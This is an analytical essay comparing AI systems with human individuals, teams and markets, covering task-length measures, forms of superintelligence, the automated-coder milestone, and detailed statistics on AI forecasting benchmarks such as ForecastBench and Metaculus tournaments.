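METR counts a task as long only if people could not easily divide it among themselves. It treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, because a thousand people could solve them in an hour. Debugging a complex system can be a long task, because each fix reveals new problems that only someone who knows what has already been tried can understand. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's acknowledgement that none of the tasks in its original suite involved interacting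 with other autonomous agents.

A claim that an AI can do "six-month tasks" is ambiguous. One person working for six months and six people working for one month both supply six person-months of labour, but they can accomplish different things.

| Task | One person, six months | Six people, one month |
|---|---|---|
| Translate 600 unrelated letters | Finishes | Finish, five months sooner |
| Work out the design of an unfamiliar sensor | Has time to understand it deeply | Each has only a month to understand it |
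| Write a medical guideline covering six specialties | Has to learn five of them | Each already knows one |

In Ngo's notation, the individual working for six months sets the standard for a (6 months, 1)-AGI, and the team of six working for one month sets it for a (1 month, 6)-AGI. An AI could beat the individual but lose to the team on the guideline, or do the reverse on the sensor. If extra time and extra people never hurt, an AI that beat six people working for six months would beat both, but beating one doesn't imply beating the other. The guideline doesn't fit on METR's scale, because it takes a month of work by six people who know different things, and METR's human times come from individuals. Anyone who forecasts when AI will do "six-month projects" should say how many people the project normally takes and how long they need.

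### Speed, numbers and quality

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence combines many lesser minds into a whole that far outperforms any existing group. A quality superintelligence thinks better than humans can, however many of them work together and however long they take.

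AISafety.info, which publishes introductory articles on AI safety, applies the scheme to corporations. They come closest to the collective form, because they can do work far beyond any individual if it can be split into pieces that one person can handle. Designing every part of a smartphone is an example. They lack superhuman speed, because hiring more people would not let them write an operating system in one minute. They also lack superhuman quality. Ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent Einstein's theory of general relativity.

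The Einstein example depends on how small an average physicist's chance of finding the theory was. If each of the ten thousand had independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance, the probability that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. If each had had a 1 in a billion chance, the probability would be about 1 in 100,000. So having more people can sometimes make up for lower individual ability, but only if each person's chance of success is not too small.

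Ngo's definition captures some of these forms better than others. Raising *n* makes the human side a stronger collective. If an AI still wins at a task that cannot be divided among people, it must be winning through the quality of its thinking or the amount of time it spends thinking. The definition hardly measures speed, because the AI has no time limit.

### Are corporations already superintelligent?

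Some writers think superhuman artificial agents have existed for a long time. In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, Kuipers (2012) argues that corporations are intelligent agents. He uses a textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. Corporations have goals and plan how to achieve them. They keep some of their knowledge in files and most of it in employees' heads, and they reach decisions partly through set procedures. Large corporations are also distinct from even their most powerful members. Apple, for example, dismissed its co-founder Steve Jobs in 1985.

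Kuipers makes a good case that corporations are agents, but the textbook definition of an agent is broad enough to include a thermostat, so being one is little evidence of capability. Kuipers himself thinks that corporations lack a conscience and an imagination, and that individual people are far better at innovative design.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, disputes the claim about ability. He argues that corporations are superhuman only at work that many people can do in parallel. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could alone. But if a company the size of Microsoft had taken up the board game Go in 2010, it could have done little more than pick its strongest player, and it would have lost to the world champion.

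His other example is a real game from 1999, in which Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, beat "the World", tens of thousands of people who voted on each move over the internet. A single game is weak evidence, and this one tested only one way of combining people's judgments, a vote in which a beginner counted as much as a master. A smaller team of masters might have done better. Still, the result fits Yudkowsky's point, because a crowd that size should have won easily if chess analysis added up across people as engineering work does.

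Yudkowsky also asks whether anyone can predict a corporation's mistakes. An agent is epistemically efficient if an observer cannot predict the errors in its estimates. Economists often claim this of prices in liquid markets. An efficient agent's estimates may still be far off. Someone who gives a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of heads is efficient, because nobody can predict whether that estimate will prove too high or too low. An agent is instrumentally efficient if an observer cannot find a better way for it to reach its goals.

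A commenter under the AI Impacts article illustrates instrumental efficiency with chess programs. A grandmaster who sees a modern program make a strange move should conclude that she has missed something. Nobody trusts corporate strategy that much, and the commenter doubts that anyone could pay a corporation for a nuclear plant design and be confident that no human had a better one. Yudkowsky adds that very few companies even run internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on outcomes such as a launch date, perhaps because the results embarrass overconfident managers.

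A reply in the same comments points out that instrumental efficiency is relative. Perhaps no corporation is efficient compared with the smartest other institutions, such as markets, but a future institution could still be efficient relative to the people who set it up and try to control it. This is right, and the chess example already assumes it, since the program is efficient relative to the grandmaster but might not be relative to a stronger program. Similarly, Boeing is probably efficient relative to its passengers when it designs a wing, because a passenger is very unlikely to suggest an improvement, but it is much less likely to be efficient relative to a rival's engineers.

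The reply does not make corporations superintelligent in Yudkowsky's sense, which requires efficiency relative to all humans and in the real world generally. But it turns a dispute about a label into something researchers could measure, by asking outsiders to propose better decisions before the results are known and counting how often the outsiders are right. Complaints after a product has failed would not count, because mistakes are easy to find in hindsight.

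### The automated coder

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, uses a narrower milestone called the automated coder. This is an AI that can do all the coding work of a leading AI project and so replace its entire coding staff. The definition specifies much of what Ngo leaves open: the group is an actual workforce with its existing organisation, the task is the code that the project needs, and the AI can use only as much computing power as the project can spare.

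Forecasts of the milestone still rely on comparisons with individuals. Witkin reports that the AI Futures Project called METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AIs. But a coding department has to agree on interfaces, remember why an old system works as it does and respond when researchers change their minds. An AI could have a very long time horizon on self-contained tasks and still be unable to do these things. The trend in time horizons is therefore evidence that the milestone is getting closer, but reaching a particular horizon cannot show that an AI has met it.

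The share of code that AI writes doesn't show whether a project can do without its human coders. If AI writes 95 per cent of the lines and people have to write the remaining 5 per cent before anything runs, the project still needs its coders. The clearest evidence that it doesn't need them would be a project that moved all its human coders to other work for several months and kept up its pace, with no researchers filling in for them.

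A weaker test is whether a project would rather lose its human coders than its AI coding tools. Suppose a project advances at a speed of 10 with both, 4 with AI alone and 3 with people alone. It would rather lose the people, even though losing them would cut its speed by 60 per cent.

No AI system had met the stricter test for an automated coder by late 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded on their own in only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff told METR that research at the company advances mainly with AI assistance.

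## AI forecasters and panels of human forecasters

Several organisations regularly test AI against panels of expert forecasters, though nobody has yet tested an AI against a whole coding department. Forecasting suits this kind of comparison because both sides can put probabilities on the same events, and nobody has to judge whose answer was better. The answers also can't be in a model's training data, because the events haven't happened yet.

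### The Brier score and the panel's median

A forecast's Brier score is its squared error, so lower is better. If a forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance of rain tomorrow, her score will be (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50 per cent to every question always scores 0.25.

Forecasters cannot improve their expected Brier score by exaggerating. If the true chance of rain is 80 per cent, a forecaster who says so averages 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If she says 99 per cent, she scores almost perfectly on wet days but 0.98 on dry ones, and averages about 0.20.

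A panel's joint forecast is often the median of its members' forecasts, which is the middle one when they are put in order. In this example, three people forecast three events, all of which happen.

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 90% | 90% | 30% | 0.17 |
| Second forecaster | 90% | 30% | 90% | 0.17 |
| Third forecaster | 30% | 90% | 90% | 0.17 |
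| Median | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01 |

Each forecaster makes one bad mistake. The median makes none, because the other two are right each time.

On any single yes-or-no question, the median forecast always ranks in the middle of the panel, because half the members gave the actual outcome a higher probability than the median did and half gave it a lower one. It ranks higher over many questions because different members beat it each time. This advantage disappears if one member is better than the others on nearly every question, or if the members all make the same mistakes.

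Metaculus publishes a median of all its users' forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones. Wilson (2026) reports in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* that this median has ranked among the site's ten best forecasters in every two-year period since 2016.

### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of exceptional accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) describe its original design in *ForecastBench*.

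Every night, ForecastBench's software collects questions from nine sources. Four are websites where people bet on or forecast events: Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. ForecastBench calls the questions from these sites market questions. The other five sources are datasets, such as Yahoo Finance and ACLED, a database of conflicts and protests. The software fills in templates to turn their data into dataset questions, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10 per cent by a given date.

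Every two weeks, the software draws 1,000 questions, with equal numbers from each source, and AI developers have 24 hours to submit forecasts. Half the questions are about pairs of events, such as a recession and a record high in the stock market, and for these a system gives the probability of each combination of outcomes. For a question about a single event, it gives one forecast if the question comes from a market, or eight if it comes from a dataset, for dates between a week and ten years away.

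Market questions can stay open for a long time, so until one resolves, ForecastBench scores each forecast against the website's crowd forecast from the day before. This produces early results but can temporarily penalise a forecaster who is more accurate than the crowd. If the crowd says 30 per cent and a forecaster says 80, her provisional score is 0.25, while a system that copied the crowd gets a perfect 0. If the event then happens, her score becomes 0.04 and the system's becomes 0.49.

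The human panel answered 200 of the 1,000 questions in mid-2024. The researchers left out the paired questions because expert forecasters are expensive. The superforecasters' median forecast beat the best of 17 language models (p < 0.001). Leading models of the time, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, did about as well as the median forecast of people with little or no forecasting experience.

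### Comparing scores on different questions

The AI systems of 2026 answered different questions from the superforecasters of 2024, and easy questions produce good Brier scores for everyone. ForecastBench therefore adjusts scores for difficulty, broadly by comparing each forecaster with others who answered the same questions. A standard set of models takes part in every round, which helps to connect the old questions with the new ones.

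Suppose the superforecasters scored 0.10 on questions where a reference model scored 0.15, and two years later a new AI system scores 0.08 on questions where the same model scores 0.12. The new system has the better raw score, but it beats the reference model by only 0.04, compared with 0.05 for the superforecasters, so the superforecasters are slightly ahead after adjustment.

This adjustment works only if the reference model is as good at the new questions as it was at the old ones. A model trained in 2024 knows less about 2026 than about earlier years, and unless it gets fresh news, it will do worse even if the questions are no harder. The adjustment would then make the new questions look harder than they are and the new system look better than it is. Using many reference models and replacing them gradually reduces the problem, but each replacement adds some uncertainty.

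### Likely parity in July 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system came from the company Cassi AI. The institute tested whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters, and the one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.14 means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck with the questions would still produce a gap at least that large, in the same direction, 14 per cent of the time.

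A high p-value is weak evidence of equal ability, because a test with too few questions would not distinguish even forecasters who differ considerably in ability. The institute says that the 95 per cent confidence intervals of many entries overlap substantially with the superforecasters', and that this fits parity better than an AI lead. It also warns that the rankings may change as more questions resolve, and that its comparison with the 2024 panel becomes less reliable over time.

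AI systems caught up first on dataset questions, in May. Forecasters do well on these by looking up a lot of data and working out how often something has happened before, which language models do quickly. In July, Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which no named system had done before. The institute considers this more significant because market questions often involve unusual events that need judgement.

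A separate preliminary leaderboard covers only dataset questions and ranks new entries after about ten days, compared with 50 days for the main one. By July, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters there. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind models were ahead on this leaderboard in March 2026, but three of them had fallen behind by mid-April as more questions resolved. When many systems compete, the leader has usually had some good luck. Luck alone is unlikely to put 17 entries ahead, but their results are not independent, since three came from one developer, Torchcast, and many probably faced the same questions.

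### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions to governments, charities and companies, so it has a commercial reason to doubt that AI has caught up. But its criticisms are specific enough to check, and the Forecasting Research Institute concedes some of them.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* first objects that constantly improving AI systems are competing with a human panel that has not been updated since 2024. The panel's age may matter because forecasters' tools have changed. Telling the Future notes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. A panel assembled in 2026 might therefore do better than the one from 2024, and the comparison would then be between AI and people who use AI.

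The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. If the AI systems and the superforecasters answer the same questions, the researchers will no longer need to extrapolate from 2024. Good Judgment predicts that repeating the old design would only update the human baseline, without addressing its second objection, which concerns the superforecasters' working conditions. They faced many questions under severe time pressure, worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. About eight people answered each question, while Good Judgment's clients usually get at least 16, who can discuss the question and change their minds.

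The lack of discussion probably hurts the panel more than its small size does. If the forecasters' errors correlate at 0.3, eight of them have an effective size of 2.6 independent forecasters, and 16 have an effective size of only 2.9. Good Judgment cites randomised research in which teams of forecasters consistently did better than individuals.

A third objection is that the questions are unrepresentative. All of them have yes-or-no answers, and even some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, depend mainly on data. Good Judgment says that its clients more often ask about new geopolitical situations with little data, and often need a range of possible outcomes. Developers also know where the dataset questions come from and can prepare for them. These are good reasons not to assume that parity extends to every kind of forecast, but they don't change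 how well the AI systems did on these questions.

A conditional question asks how likely one event would be if another happened, for example how likely a stock-market crash would be if a particular candidate won an election. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute thought in autumn 2026 that AI was still behind the best superforecasters.

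Good Judgment also suspects that some systems copy market prices, which is a matter of whether their forecasts add anything to the price.

Some of its evidence soon became outdated. In April it called the superforecasters' lead on market questions "commanding". They had 80.3 points on the Brier Index, where 100 is perfect and 50 is what someone gets by always answering 50 per cent, and the nearest AI had 75.8. The figures fit the formula

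Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score),

with Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059. Good Judgment points out that the AI's score was therefore about 50 per cent worse. Yet Cassi was ahead on these questions by July. Good Judgment's reply that month also mentioned that Metaculus's professionals had won every contest "by a large margin". Metaculus's next results showed that this was no longer true.

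### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus's tournaments don't need to adjust for question difficulty, because its Pro Forecasters and the bots answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the combined forecast of ten Pros beat that of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points a question. The two-sided p-value was 0.935, so two equally good teams would finish at least that far apart about 94% of the time.

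A negative score in the table means that the Pros did better. The last interval is a rough calculation from the p-value.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
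| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically put about 18 per cent less probability, in relative terms, on what happened. Nearly all of this gap closed between mid-2025 and spring 2026. The further change by summer was not statistically significant (p = 0.784). The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score, but it is weaker evidence of parity because its interval is almost twice as wide and either side could be several points ahead.

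The spring interval was less than half as wide as the one from the second quarter of 2025, although the number of questions was similar, so the two teams must have disagreed much less than before. Improvements in the bots and the Pros' use of AI for research would both increase agreement, and the scores can't show how much each contributed.

Newer models and better scaffolds probably both helped the bots. In the second quarter of 2025, a simple Metaculus bot that ran OpenAI's o3 model with a standard prompt came second out of 96. By spring 2026, none of Metaculus's simple bots made the top ten. Wilson compared eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much reasoning the model did before answering, and the bot that reasoned more won in every pair. Developers can also test changes on past events, as Hindustan Times explains, by repeatedly running a bot with only the information available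 at the time. People who already know the outcome can't repeat the exercise in this way.

Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would overtake its Pros by mid-2027. That projection came from a leaderboard of models given a standard prompt, so it doesn't conflict with specially built bots coming close to the Pros a year earlier.

The Pros were further ahead as individuals. In summer, four of them beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. Beating every bot is impressive because 274 bots competed and any of them could have got lucky. But in spring the Pros could see each other's forecasts, so even an individual Pro's score partly reflected the panel's work.

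### How Metaculus chose the ten bots

A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros in summer, so the near-tie depended on picking good bots. In spring, Metaculus picked bots by their results on the questions the Pros never saw, which were about two thirds of the total, according to Wilson. Two bots that finished in the top ten over the whole season, cassi and jonahSingerbot, did not qualify for the team.

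This method keeps luck on the shared questions out of the selection, but a smaller advantage for the bots may remain. Metaculus chose the Pros for their results in earlier tournaments, whereas it chose the bots for their results in the same season. A customer in January could not have known which bots would do best by April. Similar events can also come up in both sets of questions. If a bot happened to forecast higher oil prices in a season when prices rose, it might be selected for its score on one set and then do well on the other for the same reason. Choosing the bots before the season would prevent this, but it would exclude new bots and ignore improvements that developers make during the season.

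In spring, small teams of two to ten bots all scored around −2, which was better than the top bot alone. Scores got worse as teams grew to about 50 bots, then levelled off. The median counts every bot's forecast equally, so weak bots largely determine the result once they outnumber strong ones. Many bots also use the same few models, so another bot often adds little new information.

### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

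An AI won the Metaculus Cup in the same summer that the Pros took the top four places in FutureEval. Other AIs came second and fifth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, told Hindustan Times that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. His AI beat bots from four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

The two results are compatible, partly because the contests differ in who takes part. Metaculus selects its Pros, while Cup entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. The Cup also ranks entrants individually, so it gives no credit for the accuracy of a group's combined forecast. Ten people could each finish below the winning bot even if their median forecast would have beaten it.

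The scoring also differs. The Cup rewards entrants for being close to the truth for as long as possible, so they benefit from forecasting early and updating often. A bot can check the news on every question every day, which few people have time to do. FutureEval counts only the forecast that stands when a question closes.

Finally, winning a contest takes luck. The Cup has about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten. In the spring Cup, people took the first two places and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third, but Preseen missed the top five in summer.

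The more rivals a forecaster has, the less likely she is to win, even if she is the best. Suppose, as a simple model, that she is ten points better than each of a hundred equally good rivals, and that luck adds or subtracts about ten points from everyone's score (the standard deviation of a bell curve). She will win only about one season in twelve, because one of the hundred will usually have a very lucky season. An AI could similarly win the Cup when the best forecaster in it was a person, or the reverse.

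*Telling the Future* compares such contests to exhibition matches, although its author works with Preseen and could have claimed more. The other high places AIs achieved are better evidence of their ability than the win alone, because several high finishes would take more luck than one. AIs held half of the top ten places in August, shortly before the contest ended.

### Comparing like with like

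| Who competed | Contest | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One AI against one person | FutureEval, summer 2026 | Four Pros beat every bot, and the best bot beat the other six Pros |
| One AI against one person | Metaculus Cup, summer 2026 | AIs came first, second and fifth |
| One AI against a panel | FutureEval, spring 2026 | The top bot was 4.51 points behind the combined Pros |
| One AI against a panel | ForecastBench, July 2026 | No clear difference between the best AI and the superforecasters' median |
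| AI team against human team | FutureEval, summer 2026 | The bots were 0.26 points behind, with no clear difference |

Comparing a single AI with a panel's median forecast favours the panel, because the median is usually more accurate than most of the members' own forecasts. This advantage partly explains why superforecasters beat single models on ForecastBench in 2024. An AI that matches the median has therefore probably outperformed most of the panel's members.

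By 2026 this imbalance was smaller, because the leading "single" AI, Cassi's system, was itself a kind of team. It breaks a question into smaller ones and searches for recent information. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and produces the final answer. The superforecasters were a crowd whose members hardly talked to each other. ForecastBench is therefore evidence that the best AI systems match such a crowd, but it does not show how they would do against superforecasters working as a team.

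FutureEval comes closer to testing that, because its Pros could discuss the questions. They still finished only narrowly ahead. But its questions resolve within months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI start-up Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement still has an edge on questions that take years to resolve. Capable AI forecasters have not existed long enough to test this properly.

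## AI forecasts and market prices

In a prediction market, people bet on future events, and the price of a bet serves as the group's forecast. The usual contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If it costs 70 cents, a trader who thinks the event has an 80 per cent chance expects to gain 10 cents by buying it. A trader who thinks the chance is 60 per cent can pay about 30 cents for the opposite contract, which pays $1 if the event doesn't happen. These trades move the price until few people think another bet is worthwhile, so a price of 70 cents implies a probability of about 70 per cent.

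Prices react quickly to news. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a report from the investment firm Bridgewater, gives the example of a contract on whether the AI model Grok 4 would come out before the end of 2025. When Elon Musk announced in June that it would come out just after 4 July, the price jumped to between 95 and 99 cents.

A market price is usually harder to beat than the median forecast of a panel. If one panel member learns something decisive, the median hardly moves, but a trader who learns it can keep buying until the price reflects it. People who know nothing about a question have a reason not to trade, and those who are often wrong lose money and have less to bet next time. If a market were epistemically efficient, no AI could predict its errors.

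*Kalshi maintains a 'perfect forecast record' in predicting Fed rate decisions* (Angelo, 2026) reports on a study in which Kalshi, a large American prediction market, did better than professional forecasters. A perfect record presumably means that the outcome with the highest price happened each time. This is easier than it sounds, because the Federal Reserve usually signals its decisions in advance.

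Prices are less reliable when few people trade. ForecastBench also takes its "market" questions from four sources that work differently. Among them, Polymarket uses real money, Manifold uses play money, and Metaculus combines its users' forecasts without any trading.

### Accuracy, added information and profit

An AI's forecasts can be less accurate than the market price and still contain information that the price doesn't reflect. Trading on that information can still lose money, because trading has costs. Comparisons with markets therefore have to assess accuracy, added information and profit separately.

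Suppose a contract's price is 70 cents and an AI gives the event an 80% chance. One outcome isn't enough to tell whether the market or the AI was right, so imagine many cases with the same price and forecast. A trader who follows the AI buys the contract each time. She pays 71 cents, because sellers ask for slightly more than the last price, plus an assumed fee of 2 cents, for a total of 73 cents per contract.

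| How often the event happens | More accurate forecast | Does the AI add information? | Average result per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Price | No | Loses 3 cents |
| 72% | Price | Yes | Loses 1 cent |
| 74% | Price | Yes | Gains 1 cent |
| 80% | AI | Yes | Gains 7 cents |

When a market price implies a 70 per cent chance of an event and an AI forecasts 80 per cent, the AI is more accurate only if such events happen more than 75 per cent of the time, the midpoint of the two forecasts. But the AI's forecast adds information if the frequency is above 70 per cent, because a weighted average of the two forecasts then does better than the price alone. At 74 per cent, for example, the best average gives the price a weight of 60 per cent and the AI 40 per cent. A trader who buys at the market price because of the AI's forecast makes money at that frequency, even though the price is the better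 forecast.

Her profit also depends on liquidity, the amount she can trade without moving the price. If sellers offer only 500 contracts at 71 cents, she can expect to make $5 on them in the 74 per cent case. To buy more she has to pay more, and at 72 cents plus the fee she can no longer expect a profit.

Real differences in accuracy are hard to detect. If an AI forecasts 80 per cent and the market 70 per cent for events that happen 80 per cent of the time, the AI's forecast is exactly right, but its Brier score (lower is better) is only 0.01 lower than the market's on average. On a single question, the AI's score is 0.05 lower if the event happens and 0.15 higher if it doesn't. This difference has a standard deviation of 0.08, so it takes about 250 independent questions for the average advantage to reach twice its standard error.

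### Scoring well by repeating the price

ForecastBench gives forecasters a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. A system can therefore score well by repeating that price, without any knowledge of the world. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculates that such a system would have scored 70.93 on the Brier Index on 11 August 2026.

ForecastBench runs its own baseline models twice on the same questions, with and without the market price in the prompt. Without the price, their median score was 51.5, hardly better than answering 50 per cent to every question. With the price, it was 68.1, which is still lower than the models would have scored by copying the price exactly.

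Alur and colleagues found the same problem in the original ForecastBench study. The best model overall was given the market price in its prompt, but its Brier score on the market questions was 0.109, worse than the 0.096 for the price alone.

According to Good Judgment, forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. This suggests that the model may have copied the prices, but doesn't prove it. On half of ForecastBench's market questions, the price is within five percentage points of 0 or 100 per cent, so any sensible forecast will be close to it. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one wrote that a price of 36 per cent was "about right".

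### The copier line

Dominus uses the term "copier line" for the score a forecaster would get by submitting the market price. Dominus is a pseudonym, so readers can't judge the analysis by its author's record. But they can check it, because the post explains the method, links to the code and uses ForecastBench's published data.

The analysis covers 527 entries with forecasts on at least 50 market questions whose outcomes were known. For each entry, Dominus subtracted the market's Brier score from the entry's score on every question and averaged the differences. Dominus then resampled the questions 2,000 times to estimate how much the average could vary by chance. With 527 tests, some entries would seem to beat the market by chance, so Dominus applied a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5 per cent. After this correction, 442 entries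 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

Two forecasters came close: Cassi's system of May 2026, which beat the market price by 0.022 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.0055 to 0.0403), and the superforecasters' median, which beat it by 0.0173 (0.0016 to 0.0354). Without the correction, their p-values are 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that one may use the uncorrected values because others had singled out these two forecasters weeks earlier.

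This argument works well for the superforecasters, because ForecastBench's designers chose them as the human standard before anyone knew how they would score. It is much weaker for Cassi. The Forecasting Research Institute highlighted Cassi's system in July because it led the leaderboard, and the August analysis reused questions that had put it in the lead. The superforecasters' result has a different weakness, its small sample of 57 questions.

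The figure of 442 also overstates how many entries added nothing to the price they were given. Dominus compared them with the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days newer. That newer price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 compared with 0.0843, so an entry that simply copied the older price would also have done worse than it. Of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 204 did no better than copying the older price would have. The other 69 did at least slightly better, although some may have done so through luck or by looking up a newer price.

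The analysis also explains why the superforecasters' published score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts date from 2024. The published score is

100 × (1 − √(*d* + *C*)),

where *d* is the forecaster's average difference from the market and *C* is the market's own average Brier score on all the questions. The superforecasters' *d* stayed at −0.0173, but *C* rose by 37 per cent as harder questions resolved. Anyone comparing forecasters across dates should therefore use *d*.

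### A system that beat the price on past questions

*Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, April 2026) reported that an AI system called BLF clearly beat the market baseline. The paper tested BLF on 400 past ForecastBench questions, half of them market questions. BLF searches the web in up to ten steps. After each step, it rewrites a short summary of the evidence for and against the event, along with a probability. It runs this process five times for each question and averages the results.

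On the market questions, BLF had a Brier Index of 77.1 without the market price and 85.2 with it, while the price alone scored 81.5. Without the price, BLF was less accurate than the market, but it added information to the price, and the resulting 3.7-point lead over the price alone was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Four other systems that had the price, including an older one from Cassi, were statistically indistinguishable from the price alone, which agrees with Dominus's results.

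The baseline may have been too easy to beat, though. It appears to be the price from the question set, which was about ten days old, while BLF could search for news up to the forecast date. For questions from Polymarket and Manifold, BLF could also look up recent prices. BLF's lead was about 0.012 in Brier score, and Dominus found that using a price ten days newer improved the Brier score by about 0.008 on a larger set of questions. The question sets differ, so these figures aren't directly comparable, but fresher information could account for much of the lead. Only about 25 of the 200 market questions resolved yes, so a few surprising events could also have had a large effect.

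### How backtests leak answers

Murphy's study is a backtest, in which the system forecasts past events as if they had not happened. The method gives quick results on many questions, but the system may find out the answer, for example if a model read about the event during training. To keep answers out of the training data, Murphy used ForecastBench questions from after that data ended.

Web searches are harder to control. Alur and colleagues describe a question about whether Alphabet's share price would reach $190 by December 2024. A harmless-looking search for "Google stock price analysis" could return an article reporting that it did. Filtering out later articles doesn't fully solve the problem, because websites update old pages without changing their dates.

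BLF tries to keep out information from after the forecast date. Its search engine filters pages by date, and a second language model removes any results that mention later events. Its data tools provide data only up to the forecast date, and the system can't open web pages that might give the official outcome. Another model then checked 2,272 search results from half of the questions. It judged that the filter had let through 1,375 results, of which 21, or 1.5 per cent, contained leaks.

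The leaks make up a small share of the search results but may affect a larger share of the questions. If each leak concerned a different question, about a tenth of the 200 questions checked would be affected. A leak can also improve a forecast a great deal. When Murphy gave BLF the price and let it search without a date limit, its score on market questions rose from 84.2 to about 91, a gain nearly twice as large as its lead over the price.

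Alur and colleagues estimated a similar leak rate for their own system, about 1.65 per cent of search results. To test how much the leaks mattered, they replaced the system's forecast with 50 per cent on every question with at least five suspicious results. Its Brier score on ForecastBench barely changed, rising from 0.1159 to 0.1166. Leaks therefore probably don't explain that system's results, although this is weak evidence about other systems.

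### The AIA Forecaster alone and combined with the market

Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster has several agents research each question independently. A supervising agent looks for disagreements between them and runs more searches to resolve them. A formula then moves the forecast away from 50 per cent, because language models' forecasts tend to be too close to it.

For a harder test than ForecastBench, Alur and colleagues collected 322 markets on politics, economics and technology that had substantial trading. They asked about each market at five dates, for 1,610 questions in total. The AI system had a Brier score of 0.126, worse than the market's 0.111. A weighted average of the two scored 0.106, with about a third of the weight on the AI (95 per cent confidence interval 12 to 47 per cent). Combining the AI's forecasts with the market price therefore improved accuracy, even though the AI was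 less accurate than the price, as in the 74 per cent row of the earlier example.

The table converts BLF's results to Brier scores. The questions differ between rows, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Test | AI without the price | Price alone | AI and price together |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster, 1,610 questions on liquid markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 |
| AIA Forecaster, 76 ForecastBench market questions | 0.085 | 0.096 | 0.075 |
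| AIA Forecaster, 64 live markets | 0.100 | 0.111 | Not reported |
| BLF, 200 ForecastBench market questions | 0.052 | 0.034 | 0.022 |

The test on liquid markets is the most informative because it has the most questions and its prices are the hardest to beat. However, the five questions about each market share one outcome, so the 1,610 questions amount to closer to 322 independent cases. The live test ruled out leaks because the system made its forecasts in August 2025, before anyone knew the outcomes, but its 64 markets were too few to show whether the AI or the market price was more accurate.

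### The Financial Times test on interest rates

In July 2026 the Financial Times compared forecasts of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from an AI system, the market and superforecasters. Good Judgment reports that the test was a backtest starting in November 2024, with controls on the information available to the AI. The AI did about as well as the market. According to its own explanation, it "relied heavily on market-based trackers" for the April 2026 meeting, so its forecast largely repeated the market's. The newspaper concluded that the system could not yet identify where the market was wrong.

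Superforecasters seem to have done better. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* quotes earlier Financial Times figures in which they were 30 per cent more accurate than futures markets in 2024 and 2025. Before the September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100 per cent, while the market stayed in the low 90s and the AI was below 90 for a time.

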